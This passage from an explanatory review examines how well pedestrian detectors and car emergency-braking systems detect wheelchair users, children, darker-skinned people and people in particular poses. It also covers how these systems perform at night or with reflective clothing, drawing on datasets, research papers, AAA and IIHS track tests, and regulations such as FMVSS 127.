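The same study's tracking test suggests that wrong labels were the main problem. Tracking software follows each person from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues scored it partly by detection accuracy, the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, misses and false alarms. With YOLOX and the tracker ByteTrack, detection accuracy in the longer test video was 69% overall, but only 34% for pedestrians without an aid and 4% for cane users. These two groups make up 39% of the boxes. With scores that low, the overall figure could not reach 69% if every wrong label counted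 as an error, so it apparently ignores labels. The detector found most people in the video but often put them in the wrong category.

Labeling a cane user as a pedestrian is usually harmless for emergency braking, but it could matter if the system used the label to estimate how fast someone would cross the road. A tester should therefore score a detector on PMMA twice, first counting any label for a person as correct and then checking whether it chose the right label. The first score would show how many people the detector missed, which the published averages for each category do not.

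The large number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The longer test video contains 7,770 boxes around cane users, but they belong to three tracks that each follow one person, so the scores for cane users in this video depend on three people at most. Of the test images, 799 came from a recording that also supplied training images, and the rest came from the same car park on the same day. A detector could do well by learning the appearance of three particular wheelchairs.

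The results may not fully apply to cars, because a camera four metres up can see over obstacles that would hide a seated person from a camera behind a windscreen. The students may also have sat and moved differently from people who use a wheelchair every day.

Liu and colleagues knew of no other public dataset of real outdoor scenes with such a range of mobility aids. They mention an indoor hospital dataset of about 17,000 images and an outdoor one of 2,800 images that is not public. A later study of wheelchairs cites a 2023 dataset of mobility-aid users filmed by a camera at a crossroads, which is another possible source.

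### Wheelchair types and the reliability of labels

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) considers wheelchair users as passengers. A vehicle that can tell a manual wheelchair from a powered one could prepare the right boarding instructions before its passenger gets in. The paper's Wheelchair Configuration Image Dataset has 467 photographs, 354 of manual wheelchairs and 113 of powered ones, and is used only for evaluation.

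The task is to classify a wheelchair known to be in the picture as manual or powered, so the results do not measure whether a car would detect its user. The researchers trained four models on 4,362 images. The best, ConvNeXt-Tiny, correctly classified 92% of the 194 separate images in the final test, while always answering "manual" would have been right for 76%. It recognised 95% of the manual wheelchairs and 84% of the powered ones. With the two types weighted equally, strong blur lowered its score from 0.89 to 0.76 when the researchers blurred the images before shrinking them for the model, and to 0.60 when they blurred them afterwards.

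The study is more useful as an example of how to build a test slice. Ahmed and colleagues put photographs in the same part of the dataset if they came from the same uploader, web page or series, or looked nearly identical. This makes it less likely that a model does well in the final test because images of the same wheelchair were used during development. The researchers warn that the method cannot catch photographs of the same wheelchair posted by different uploaders.

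They also had two people label 102 of the images independently, and compared the results using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 1.00 for whether someone was sitting in the wheelchair, 0.86 for manual or powered, 0.73 for lighting and 0.05 for how much of the wheelchair was hidden. A slice of "partly hidden wheelchairs" based on these labels would contain different images depending on who labelled them, so its score would mean very little. Annotators would first need a clearer rule, perhaps based on the percentage of the wheelchair that is visible.

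Definitions can also conflict between datasets. Ahmed and colleagues removed 75 PMMA images from their test set because their annotators had labelled the wheelchairs as powered, while PMMA describes its wheelchair users as self-propelled.

The researchers also removed 116 candidate images because they showed children. There are good privacy reasons for this. But a child in a wheelchair is shorter than an adult in one and probably even rarer in training data, so a good result on the remaining images would not show how well a model detects children in wheelchairs.

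### Staged and simulated images as test data

The tests by Sharma, Liu and their colleagues measured how well detectors recognise people with mobility aids after training on many examples of them. They did not cover the case in Moura's anecdote, where the model had presumably seen few or none. To test that case, researchers would need to take a detector trained on ordinary driving images and run it on these datasets without further training, as Mahin and colleagues did with bad weather. All the tests used research models, so they do not show how well any vehicle on the road detects wheelchair users.

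Simulation can supply far more examples than photography can. X-World, a simulated dataset from 2021, has about 72,000 images and includes people with wheelchairs and canes. Liu and colleagues consider X-World useful for controlled experiments but note that simulated scenes often lack the complexity and variety of real ones. The tests with artificial weather gave similar reasons for caution.

The main advantage of simulated or staged scenes is that a tester can change one thing at a time. They can place a walking person in a scene, replace them with a wheelchair user at the same spot and leave everything else alone. Over $n$ such pairs, the difference in recall is

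$$R_{\text{walking}} - R_{\text{wheelchair}} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in which the detector finds only the walking person and $c$ is the number in which it finds only the wheelchair user. Suppose that in 200 pairs it finds both people 150 times, neither 20 times, only the walking person 25 times and only the wheelchair user 5 times. Recall is then 87.5% for walking people and 77.5% for wheelchair users, a difference of ten points.

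Pairing also helps detect a poor simulation. If the detector misses most of the simulated walking people too, the images are probably unrealistic and the test is of little use for judging how well it detects wheelchair users. If it finds the walking people but misses the wheelchair users, the failure is worth investigating with real recordings, though the simulated wheelchairs may still be badly drawn. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because simulated wheelchair users have only the posture, equipment and movement that a programmer has given them. For example, the simulation will not include someone who travels backwards unless the programmer has thought of it.

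Moura wants standards to stop developers from using synthetic data as a substitute for better data on disabled people. But collecting more real data is also risky, because disabled people already face more surveillance than others, and records of their disabilities could expose them to discrimination. Moura therefore also calls for rules on how developers protect the data, and for disabled people to take part in audits of the systems.

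Staged recordings with real wheelchair users would avoid some of these problems. Participants could consent to the filming, as the students in Montreal did, and bring their own wheelchairs to a site closed to traffic. A car could film them there from its normal camera height, in daylight and at night. The tester would need to recruit people with a wide range of wheelchairs and ways of moving, including people like Adam, and exclude from the test anyone who appears in the training data.

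## Children, skin tone and body pose: detection rates by group

Ordinary driving datasets contain too few wheelchair users for a reliable miss rate, but they contain several hundred children. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight research detectors on these children and about 19,500 adults. On average, the detectors missed 47% of the children and 27% of the adults. The researchers later renamed the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and a software engineering journal published it in 2025.

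The test images came from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently labelled each person who was at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them as a child or an adult and as male or female, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80 for every dataset. However, they judged age by appearance, so they may have labelled a tall teenager as an adult. The skin-tone labels, for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in BDD100K, came from an earlier study.

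The table gives the miss rates in per cent. The first four detectors are general ones, and the other four are designed for pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 26.9 | 53.0 | 8.1 | 38.8 |
| RetinaNet | 20.9 | 48.9 | 10.8 | 38.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.9 | 28.3 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7.9 | 30.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
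| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 26.9 | 46.6 | 31.1 | 38.6 |

### Percentage points and ratios

The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, so a child was 85% more likely than an adult to go undetected. The abstract of the paper's current version says the proportion of undetected children was 20.14% higher than that of adults, which is a difference in percentage points. The 19.67% in the first version is also a difference in percentage points.

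The choice of measure affects which detector looks worst for children. Faster R-CNN's miss rate was 21 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and CSP's was 13 points higher. Those gaps are fairly close, but Faster R-CNN missed children four times as often as adults, and CSP only 1.3 times as often. Faster R-CNN still missed far fewer children than CSP did, so neither the gap nor the ratio can replace the miss rate itself.

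### Why the emphasis on skin tone disappeared

The first version's title and abstract emphasized skin tone, with an average gap in miss rates of 7.5 points between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. The current abstract instead emphasizes age, and gender at night. Li and colleagues don't explain in the abstract why they dropped the skin-tone figure, but their original results suggest a reason. Almost all of the average gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, whose miss rates were 31 and 28 points higher for darker-skinned people. The gap averages 0.2 points across the other six detectors, three of which had slightly lower miss rates for darker-skinned people.

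The same two detectors account for the reported growth in the skin-tone gap at night, from 7.1 to 9.7 points. At night, the other six missed darker-skinned people about two points less often than lighter-skinned people. The night images also include only about 116 people with darker skin, judging by the published percentages.

The first version already included the gender difference at night. By day, the detectors missed about 20% of both men and women. At night, they missed 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women, and all eight detectors missed more women than men. The overall gap was only 1.1 points, which hid the difference at night. The cause is uncertain. Women are shorter on average and may wear different clothes, and either could make them harder to detect in the dark.

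King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a press release about the first version, attributes the gaps largely to training images that show more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. The results in the table fit this explanation poorly. All four general detectors came from the same public library of trained models, so they were probably trained on much the same images. Yet two had large gaps, and the other two had small gaps in the opposite direction.

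### The 2019 study of skin tone

The skin-tone labels match those in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern divided people in BDD100K into a lighter group (types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of how skin reacts to sunlight. They used only bounding boxes with an area of at least 10,000 pixels, because even the same annotator labeled smaller ones inconsistently.

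Their detectors' average precision was consistently 4% to 10% higher for the lighter group. Neither the time of day nor occlusion explained the difference. But their main test set contained only 387 people from the lighter group and 100 from the darker one. Wilson and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in a score from $n$ people as

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. For one model, 100 people and a 5% chance of error, this is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the gaps they found. By their own calculation, confirming a gap of 0.05 would take about 4,000 people from the darker group and 12,000 from the lighter one.

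Wilson and colleagues answered that the gap persisted across different models and training settings, and when they tested on the larger training set. A fluke of one training run is therefore unlikely to explain it, but running more models on the same 100 people doesn't make those people more representative. Li and colleagues criticised the study for using a single dataset, although their own skin-tone results also come from BDD100K alone. Their Faster R-CNN missed fewer people from the darker-skinned group, so the gap does not appear in every detector.

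### Children and adults at equal box height

The evidence for the age gap is much stronger, since every detector missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because children have smaller bounding boxes than adults and missed pedestrians have smaller boxes than detected ones. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that children are also scarce in driving datasets, and we can't tell from box sizes how much each cause contributes.

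To find out, a tester could sort people into bands by box height and compare children with adults in each band. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$M_C - M_A = \sum_h (q_h - p_h)\,M_{A,h} + \sum_h q_h\,(M_{C,h} - M_{A,h})$$

Here $M_C$ and $M_A$ are the overall miss rates for children and adults, $M_{C,h}$ and $M_{A,h}$ are their miss rates in height band $h$, and $q_h$ and $p_h$ are the shares of children and adults in that band. The first sum is the part of the gap due to children having smaller boxes, and the second is the part that remains at equal box height. In an invented example, the gap is about the size reported.

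| Box height | Share of adults | Share of children | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 80 pixels | 30% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| 80 to 150 pixels | 40% | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Over 150 pixels | 30% | 10% | 5% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 24.5% | 44.5% |

In this example, size accounts for 12 of the 20 points. The other eight could come from scarce training data, or from children's proportions and movements. Li and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the real split is unknown. Their released labels and results would help someone else make it.

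Even if size explained the whole gap, the danger to children would remain. With the camera from the wheelchair example, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 34 metres, but a child 1.1 metres tall reaches that height only at 22 metres. A car needs the same distance to stop for either. Measuring the risk therefore requires comparing children and adults at equal distance, though comparing them at equal box height helps identify the cause of the gap.

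The published gap is probably smaller than the gap at equal distance, because the 50-pixel minimum leaves out distant children, just as it leaves out distant wheelchair users.

### Poses that detectors miss more often

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, checked for the effect of size in a study of pose. Their sample was 194,909 people over 60 pixels tall from EuroCity Persons, for whom annotators had marked 17 joints and the direction each person faced. Software calculated from the joints whether a person's legs were together and whether either elbow was bent by at least 90 degrees. Legs counted as together if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were roughly parallel, which usually means the person is standing still.

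The researchers compared the groups with the Equal Opportunity Difference:

$$\text{EOD} = \text{MR}_{\text{minority}} - \text{MR}_{\text{majority}}$$

MR is the miss rate, and the minority is the less common group in the data. A value of zero means that people in both groups are equally likely to be detected. Each figure in the table is the miss rate for the pose named first minus the miss rate for the pose named second, averaged over eight detectors. The detectors discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.25 and missed 22.5% of people overall.

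| Pose missed more often | Compared with | Extra misses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both arms fairly straight | At least one elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |

The side view matters most for safety because a person crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side. Someone standing with their legs together may be waiting to cross.

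Rarity does not seem to explain these differences. About three quarters of the people had fairly straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with a bent elbow. Side views were also slightly more common than back views. These shares are from the test data, and the training data may differ, but a large difference is unlikely for something as ordinary as straight arms. All three poses may be harder to detect because they tend to make a person's outline narrower, so the person fills fewer pixels at the same height, but the study did not test this.

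Khoshkdahan and colleagues then repeated the tests on people over 110 pixels tall. Every difference stayed in the same direction, and the averages changed by no more than 1.4 points. Pixel height therefore explains little of the effect of pose. The researchers had no age labels, so this result does not apply to children.

With so many people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they also calculated Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference independently of the number of people:

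$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\text{MR}_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{\text{MR}_2}\right)$$

For pose, the average values of h were between 0.07 and 0.16, below the 0.2 that the researchers consider a medium effect. Occlusion had larger effects. A hidden ankle or knee raised the miss rate by about 23 points, with an h of about 0.55. On average, a hidden joint in the lower body added 21.1 points, one in the upper body 12.2 and one in the head 4.7. A person whose ankle is hidden often has other hidden joints too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a single joint, but they suggest that a parked car, which hides the legs first, makes detection much harder even when the face is in full view.

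Cascade R-CNN was the best detector, with an overall miss rate of 5.6% and the smallest average differences. The differences were small partly because a detector that misses few people has less room for a gap in percentage points. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate was 2.5 points higher for side views than for back views, compared with 2.8 points for YOLOv12-X, which missed 18.9% of people overall. Relative to each detector's overall miss rate, the gap was about three times as large for Cascade R-CNN, although it still missed far fewer of the people seen from the side.

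Fine-tuning a smaller version of YOLOv12 on CityPersons reduced most of its differences between groups, including those for hidden legs. But the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, so training on more pedestrian images can widen one gap while narrowing others.

### Crossing the slices

Separate test slices for children and for night can hide how often detectors miss children at night. The table shows the size of this effect, using the average miss rates of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested.

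| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 21.7% | 41.9% |
| Children | 43.8% | 68.5% |

The detectors missed more than two thirds of the children at night. A tester with only separate slices for children and for night would report lower miss rates, 47% for children and about 42% for people at night, because the slice for children is mostly daytime data and the slice for night consists almost entirely of adults.

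A tester might try to estimate the crossed slice by adding the two separate losses to the miss rate for adults by day. The result is 63.9%, compared with the measured 68.5%. The extra 4.6 points could mean that darkness is especially harmful to the detection of children, but they could also be due to chance. The percentages imply that there were only 71 children at night, 68 of them from EuroCity Persons. For a miss rate $M$ measured on $n$ people, the usual 95% margin is

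$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{M(1-M)}{n}}$$

The margin of error for one detector tested on 71 children is about 11 percentage points either way. For children in rain, it is about 22 points, because the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of just 20 children. The data therefore provide almost no support for the finding that rain has little effect on the gap in detection rates between children and adults.

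Simulation is one way round the shortage of people in crossed slices. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, combined photographs that carry skin-tone labels with scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. In CARLA, they could keep the street and change the fog, the darkness, the distance and the pedestrian's skin tone, gender or body size. They define a crossed group as the people who share all of several attributes under a given combination of weather and light, such as white female children in dark, foggy weather. For a measure $s$, such as recall, they look for the largest difference between any two groups:

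$$\Delta_{\text{worst}} = \max_{i,j}\,\lvert s_{g_i} - s_{g_j}\rvert$$

They also compare the average confidence of correct detections. A detector may have equal recall for two groups but assign lower confidence to one, and a car that discards low-confidence detections would then miss people in that group more often.

Pathiraja and colleagues found that skin tone and body size both affected detection, and that the size of the effect varied with the severity of the weather, the pedestrian's distance and the mix of people in the scene. Any single number for the effect of skin tone therefore depends on how the tester set up the scenes. The evidence comes from one detector, DETR, which they chose as one of the best of its type. DETR had by far the lowest score for people in Mahin and colleagues' weather tests, so other detectors may react differently. The simulated skin and fog may also differ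 from real skin and fog.

If fairness means performing equally well for every group, a detector can be fair and still perform poorly. In tests by Li and colleagues, PRNet had almost no skin-tone gap but missed about 60% of the pedestrians in both groups. PRNet would pass a test that limited only the gap, so a requirement for crossed slices also needs to set a minimum recall for each slice.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues give results for legs, arms, view and hidden joints one at a time, though they have enough data to report more combinations. For example, a person standing sideways at the kerb with their legs behind a parked car meets three of the conditions that raised the miss rate.

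### Research detectors and the systems in cars

These results come from open research models that process single camera images, and they may not hold for the multi-sensor systems in cars. Lidar should reduce any gap caused by poor contrast in the dark, but it may not close the age gap, because a child reflects fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance. Camera-only systems, such as Tesla's, do not have lidar data to help with either problem.

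Using several images makes a detector less likely to miss a pedestrian completely, but it may not make detection more equal. Suppose a detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults in a single image, and that misses in successive images are independent. Over five images, it would completely miss 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults. A child would then be about 20 times as likely as an adult to go undetected, compared with less than twice as likely in one image. Misses are not actually independent, because a child looks much the same a fraction of a second later, so using several images would help less than this calculation suggests.

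Jie Zhang, who worked on *Bias Behind the Wheel*, answered the objection in the press release from King's College London. She said that carmakers do not release the details of their detection software but usually build it on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that they have the same biases. The release names no carmaker and cites no evidence for either claim. If the details are secret, outsiders cannot easily know what the software is built on. Even a carmaker that started from an open model would probably have trained it further on its own images, and in the pose study such training considerably widened some gaps and narrowed others.

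If Zhang is right that developers keep their results secret, the gaps in their systems are unknown and could be smaller or larger than those in the research models. Other public evidence cannot easily replace the missing figures. Track tests with child dummies measure whether a car brakes in a few set scenarios, and a single crash, such as when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, does not give a miss rate. A developer could show how large the gap is between children and adults in its own system by publishing how often the complete system detects each group at the same distances, by day and at night.

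## Track tests of automatic emergency braking at night and with reflective clothing

Research detectors work on stored images, but a track test of automatic emergency braking measures how a whole production car performs, including its sensors, software, headlights and brakes. A dummy moves across or along a closed road while a car approaches at a fixed speed and the driver does not brake. The testers record whether the car hits the dummy, and at what speed. Uber had disabled this type of factory system in its test car in Tempe.

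### How a track test works

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested four 2019 saloon cars for its *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019). Its adult dummy was 71 inches (1.8 metres) tall, and its child dummy was 45 inches (1.14 metres), about the height of a seven-year-old. The dummies reflected radar and infrared light much as people do. Their legs also swung as they moved, because a walking person's legs move faster and slower than the body, which produces a distinctive radar echo.

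Light barriers along the lane started the dummy moving so that a car that did not brake would hit it with the middle of its bumper. The road was dry, and AAA cleaned the areas around the sensors before each day's testing.

Testers record impact speed because slowing down helps even when the car still hits the person. AAA (2019) puts a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death at 18% when hit at 20 mph and 47% at 30 mph. If a car travelling at speed $v_0$ begins braking at a deceleration $a$ when it is a distance $d$ from the dummy, it hits the dummy at

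$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$$

At 25 mph and a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7 metres to stop. If it starts braking at half that distance from the dummy, it hits the dummy at almost 18 mph, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same car can respond differently each time. In five daylight runs at 30 mph, the Honda Accord stopped twice and hit the adult dummy at 1, 13 and 25 mph in the other three.

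### AAA's 2019 results

The table shows how many runs ended without a collision. The child ran out from between two parked cars, and the adult crossed an open road.

| Car | Adult, day, 20 mph | Child, day, 20 mph | Adult, night, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
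| All | 8 of 20 | 2 of 19 | 0 of 16 |

The overall 40% for adults in daylight describes none of the four cars well. The Camry stopped every time, and the Malibu and the Model 3 never did. The Camry's perfect result also depended on speed. In its single run at 30 mph, it gave no alert and did not brake.

At night, with low beams on and no street lamps, none of the cars gave an alert or braked in any run. The night test was 5 mph faster than the main daylight test, but the Accord had braked in all five daylight runs at 30 mph, so speed cannot explain its result. All four owner's manuals warned that the system might not detect pedestrians at night.

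In the child test, the dummy was smaller than the adult one, and parked cars also hid it until 1.5 to 2 seconds before impact. The Camry did not react to the child at all, but the parked cars may have been the reason rather than the child's size. Testing an adult dummy stepping out from the same place would have helped separate the two causes.

Some of the failures occurred after the car had detected a danger. In daylight, the Malibu warned of the adult an average of 2.1 seconds before impact, when it was 63 feet (19 metres) away, but it did not brake appreciably in any of the five runs. In another test, with two adults standing at the side of the road, the Model 3 warned of them an average of 4.2 seconds ahead but never braked. Better recall alone would not have prevented these collisions. The makers may have set a stricter condition for braking than for a warning.

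AAA also tested the cars in a right turn, with an adult crossing the road they were turning into. None of the cars slowed in any run.

### Real crashes by day and at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found a similar difference between day and night in crash records. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes a study by Jessica Cicchino of nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes. She compared cars of the same models, from model years 2017 to 2020, with and without pedestrian braking, accounting for headlight quality and the drivers' age and gender. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per car.

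For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also knew the light, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Condition | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, unlit road | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
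| Car turning | No reduction |

The 27% average therefore doesn't show that the system had no measurable benefit in some conditions. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads.

Unlit roads often have high speed limits, so it is hard to tell from crash records alone whether automatic emergency braking failed because of darkness or speed. Track tests can separate the two by keeping speed the same. IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its standard daytime test in complete darkness, at the same speeds. Excluding one car that used only radar, performance typically fell from "superior" (the top rating) to "advanced" (the next one down) with high beams, and to "basic" (the lowest) with low beams.

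The radar-only car, a Volkswagen Taos, did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two that used cameras alone. Good headlights did not guarantee a good result either. A suitable sensor was therefore not enough, and much of the difference probably came from the software.

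### The night test and later models

IIHS added an official night test in August 2022, described in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). An adult dummy crosses the road in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph, or walks along the edge of the lane ahead of a car travelling at 25 or 37 mph. The track must be darker than 1 lux, about the light of a full moon. Testers made five runs in each condition, with high and low beams, and scored each car on its average reduction in speed.

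Of the first 23 vehicles, four earned a superior rating, seven advanced, eight basic and four no credit. In daylight, 19 of the same 23 had earned superior or advanced ratings. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every scenario, at every speed and with both beam settings. The Camry, which had not reacted to AAA's dummy in the dark three years earlier, earned a superior rating, but the Malibu still earned no credit.

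Later models did better at night, with 40% earning a superior rating by 2023, compared with 17% of the first group (IIHS, 2024). The two groups contained different kinds of vehicle, so the figures do not measure how much any one model improved. IIHS merged its day and night tests in 2024, which made night performance count towards both of its safety awards. The higher award for 2026 requires the top pedestrian rating, now called "good", and 45 vehicles had won that award by March (IIHS, 2026).

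AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) allows a more direct comparison because it tested 2024 and 2025 versions of the same four models, again at 25 mph in the dark with an adult crossing. The cars avoided 60% of the collisions, up from none in 2019. Results may again have differed widely between cars, and two runs in five still ended in a collision at a speed common in residential streets.

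IIHS's scores are also based on averages. A 50% average reduction from 25 mph could come from a car that slows to 12.5 mph in every run, a speed at which many pedestrians would survive being hit, or from one that stops in half the runs and hits the pedestrian at 25 mph without braking in the rest.

### Reflective clothing

The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear a black shirt and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) varied the clothes and the street lighting. Three 2023 SUVs drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore all black, all white, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips placed on the limbs and joints as on a road worker's outfit.

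The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams. IIHS notes that 20 lux is the federally recommended lighting for a crosswalk.

| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
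| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the dummy with reflective strips at any level of street lighting. The Forester stopped in every run except one with strips, when it slowed by more than 80%. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, there is no obvious reason for the CR-V to do worse with white clothing at 20 lux than at 10.

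David Kidd, the study's author, suspects that the moving strips confused the cars' sensors, but IIHS says the cause is not clear. Reflective strips send headlight beams back towards the car, so they look very bright to the driver and to a camera behind the windscreen, while the black cloth between them stays dark. People recognise the pattern of moving joints as someone walking, but a detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may never have learned to do so. In the camera image, the strips may look like a few separate bright bars without a human outline. Signs, posts and barriers also carry reflective material, so the software cannot treat every bright reflection as a person.

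At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for the dummy in black, so there was enough light to recognise a person. Adding the strips to black clothing reduced this to zero. The reflective jacket did not have this effect, and without street lighting the CX-5 slowed more for the jacket than for black clothing. The arrangement of the strips therefore seems to have affected the CX-5 more than their brightness alone. The CR-V never slowed for the jacket either, so glare or a different weakness in its software may have contributed.

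Radar should detect a person whether or not their clothes reflect visible light. The 2020 CR-V in IIHS's earlier tests had a camera and radar. If the 2023 model also had both, its software probably would not brake until the camera identified the object as a pedestrian. The 2019 Forester had cameras but no radar. If the 2023 model was the same, its results show that reflective strips don't always make a camera-only system fail.

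IIHS put reflective strips on black clothes in its test, while work clothing is usually bright orange or yellow. AAA's 2025 retest used a complete outfit that met ANSI Class 3, the most conspicuous class in the American standard for high-visibility clothing. In daylight, the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night, the clothing improved the response in some cases, but in others it caused the cars to miss the dummy completely. These results support IIHS's concern, although the fault does not affect every car.

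People who work beside traffic in the dark are the most exposed. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year in the United States from 2020 to 2024. Reflective clothing is still worth wearing because it helps human drivers, and Kidd said in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) that governments should keep recommending it.

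### What the rules require

IIHS's ratings are voluntary, but in March 2022 the institute petitioned regulators to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark. In 2024, NHTSA adopted such a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). The rule gave automakers until September 2029 to fit nearly all new cars and light trucks with a system that brakes for pedestrians at up to 45 mph.

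FMVSS 127's track tests require the car to avoid touching the dummy at speeds up to about 40 mph. An adult dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, in daylight and in darkness with low and high beams. A child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, but only in daylight. According to a headline in Claims Journal's *IIHS Test Shows Automakers Making Strides on Front Crash Prevention* (2025), the Trump administration was reviewing the braking rule, so its date or requirements may have changed.

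Euro NCAP is a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, though a poor rating does not keep a car off the market. It has tested pedestrian braking since 2016 and added tests in darkness in 2018. Cars approach adult and child dummies, mostly at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and some tests have the car turning at a junction. The programme introduced a new rating scheme in 2026.

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply, is legally binding but less demanding. Its original version tests pedestrian braking with a child-sized dummy crossing a dry road in daylight, and at higher speeds it allows a collision if the car has slowed enough.

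### Missing conditions and people

Neither AAA nor IIHS tested cars in rain, which lengthens the braking distance. If a wet road cuts the available deceleration from 9 to 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 10.4 metres to stop instead of 7. The car would have to recognise the pedestrian earlier, but rain also worsens its camera's view. FMVSS 127 also specifies a dry road, and its daylight tests avoid driving towards a low sun, so a car can pass without being tested in rain or glare. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's cars perform in glare.

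None of the AAA or IIHS tests used a dummy in a wheelchair. Such a dummy would be shorter than a standing one and would lack the swinging legs that help radar recognise a walking person. A car that relied on leg movement to detect pedestrians could do well in every test described here and still fail to brake for a wheelchair user. The tests also had no dummy pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was.

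IIHS left the child dummy out of its night test because few child pedestrians die at night, so the risk to a child who crosses a dark road remains unmeasured. The choice was sensible given that each run takes time and uses up dummies, but there may be few deaths only because few children are out after dark. Research detectors missed about two thirds of the children in night images.

### Better cars or better test results

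Once a tester announces a condition, carmakers can raise their ratings by improving their cars for that condition in general or by adjusting the software to the particular dummy, clothing and speeds used in the test. After IIHS made pedestrian braking a requirement for its awards in 2019, the share of systems rated superior in daylight tests rose from one in five to nearly half in two years. The poor results in the first night test suggest that this progress did not extend to the dark.

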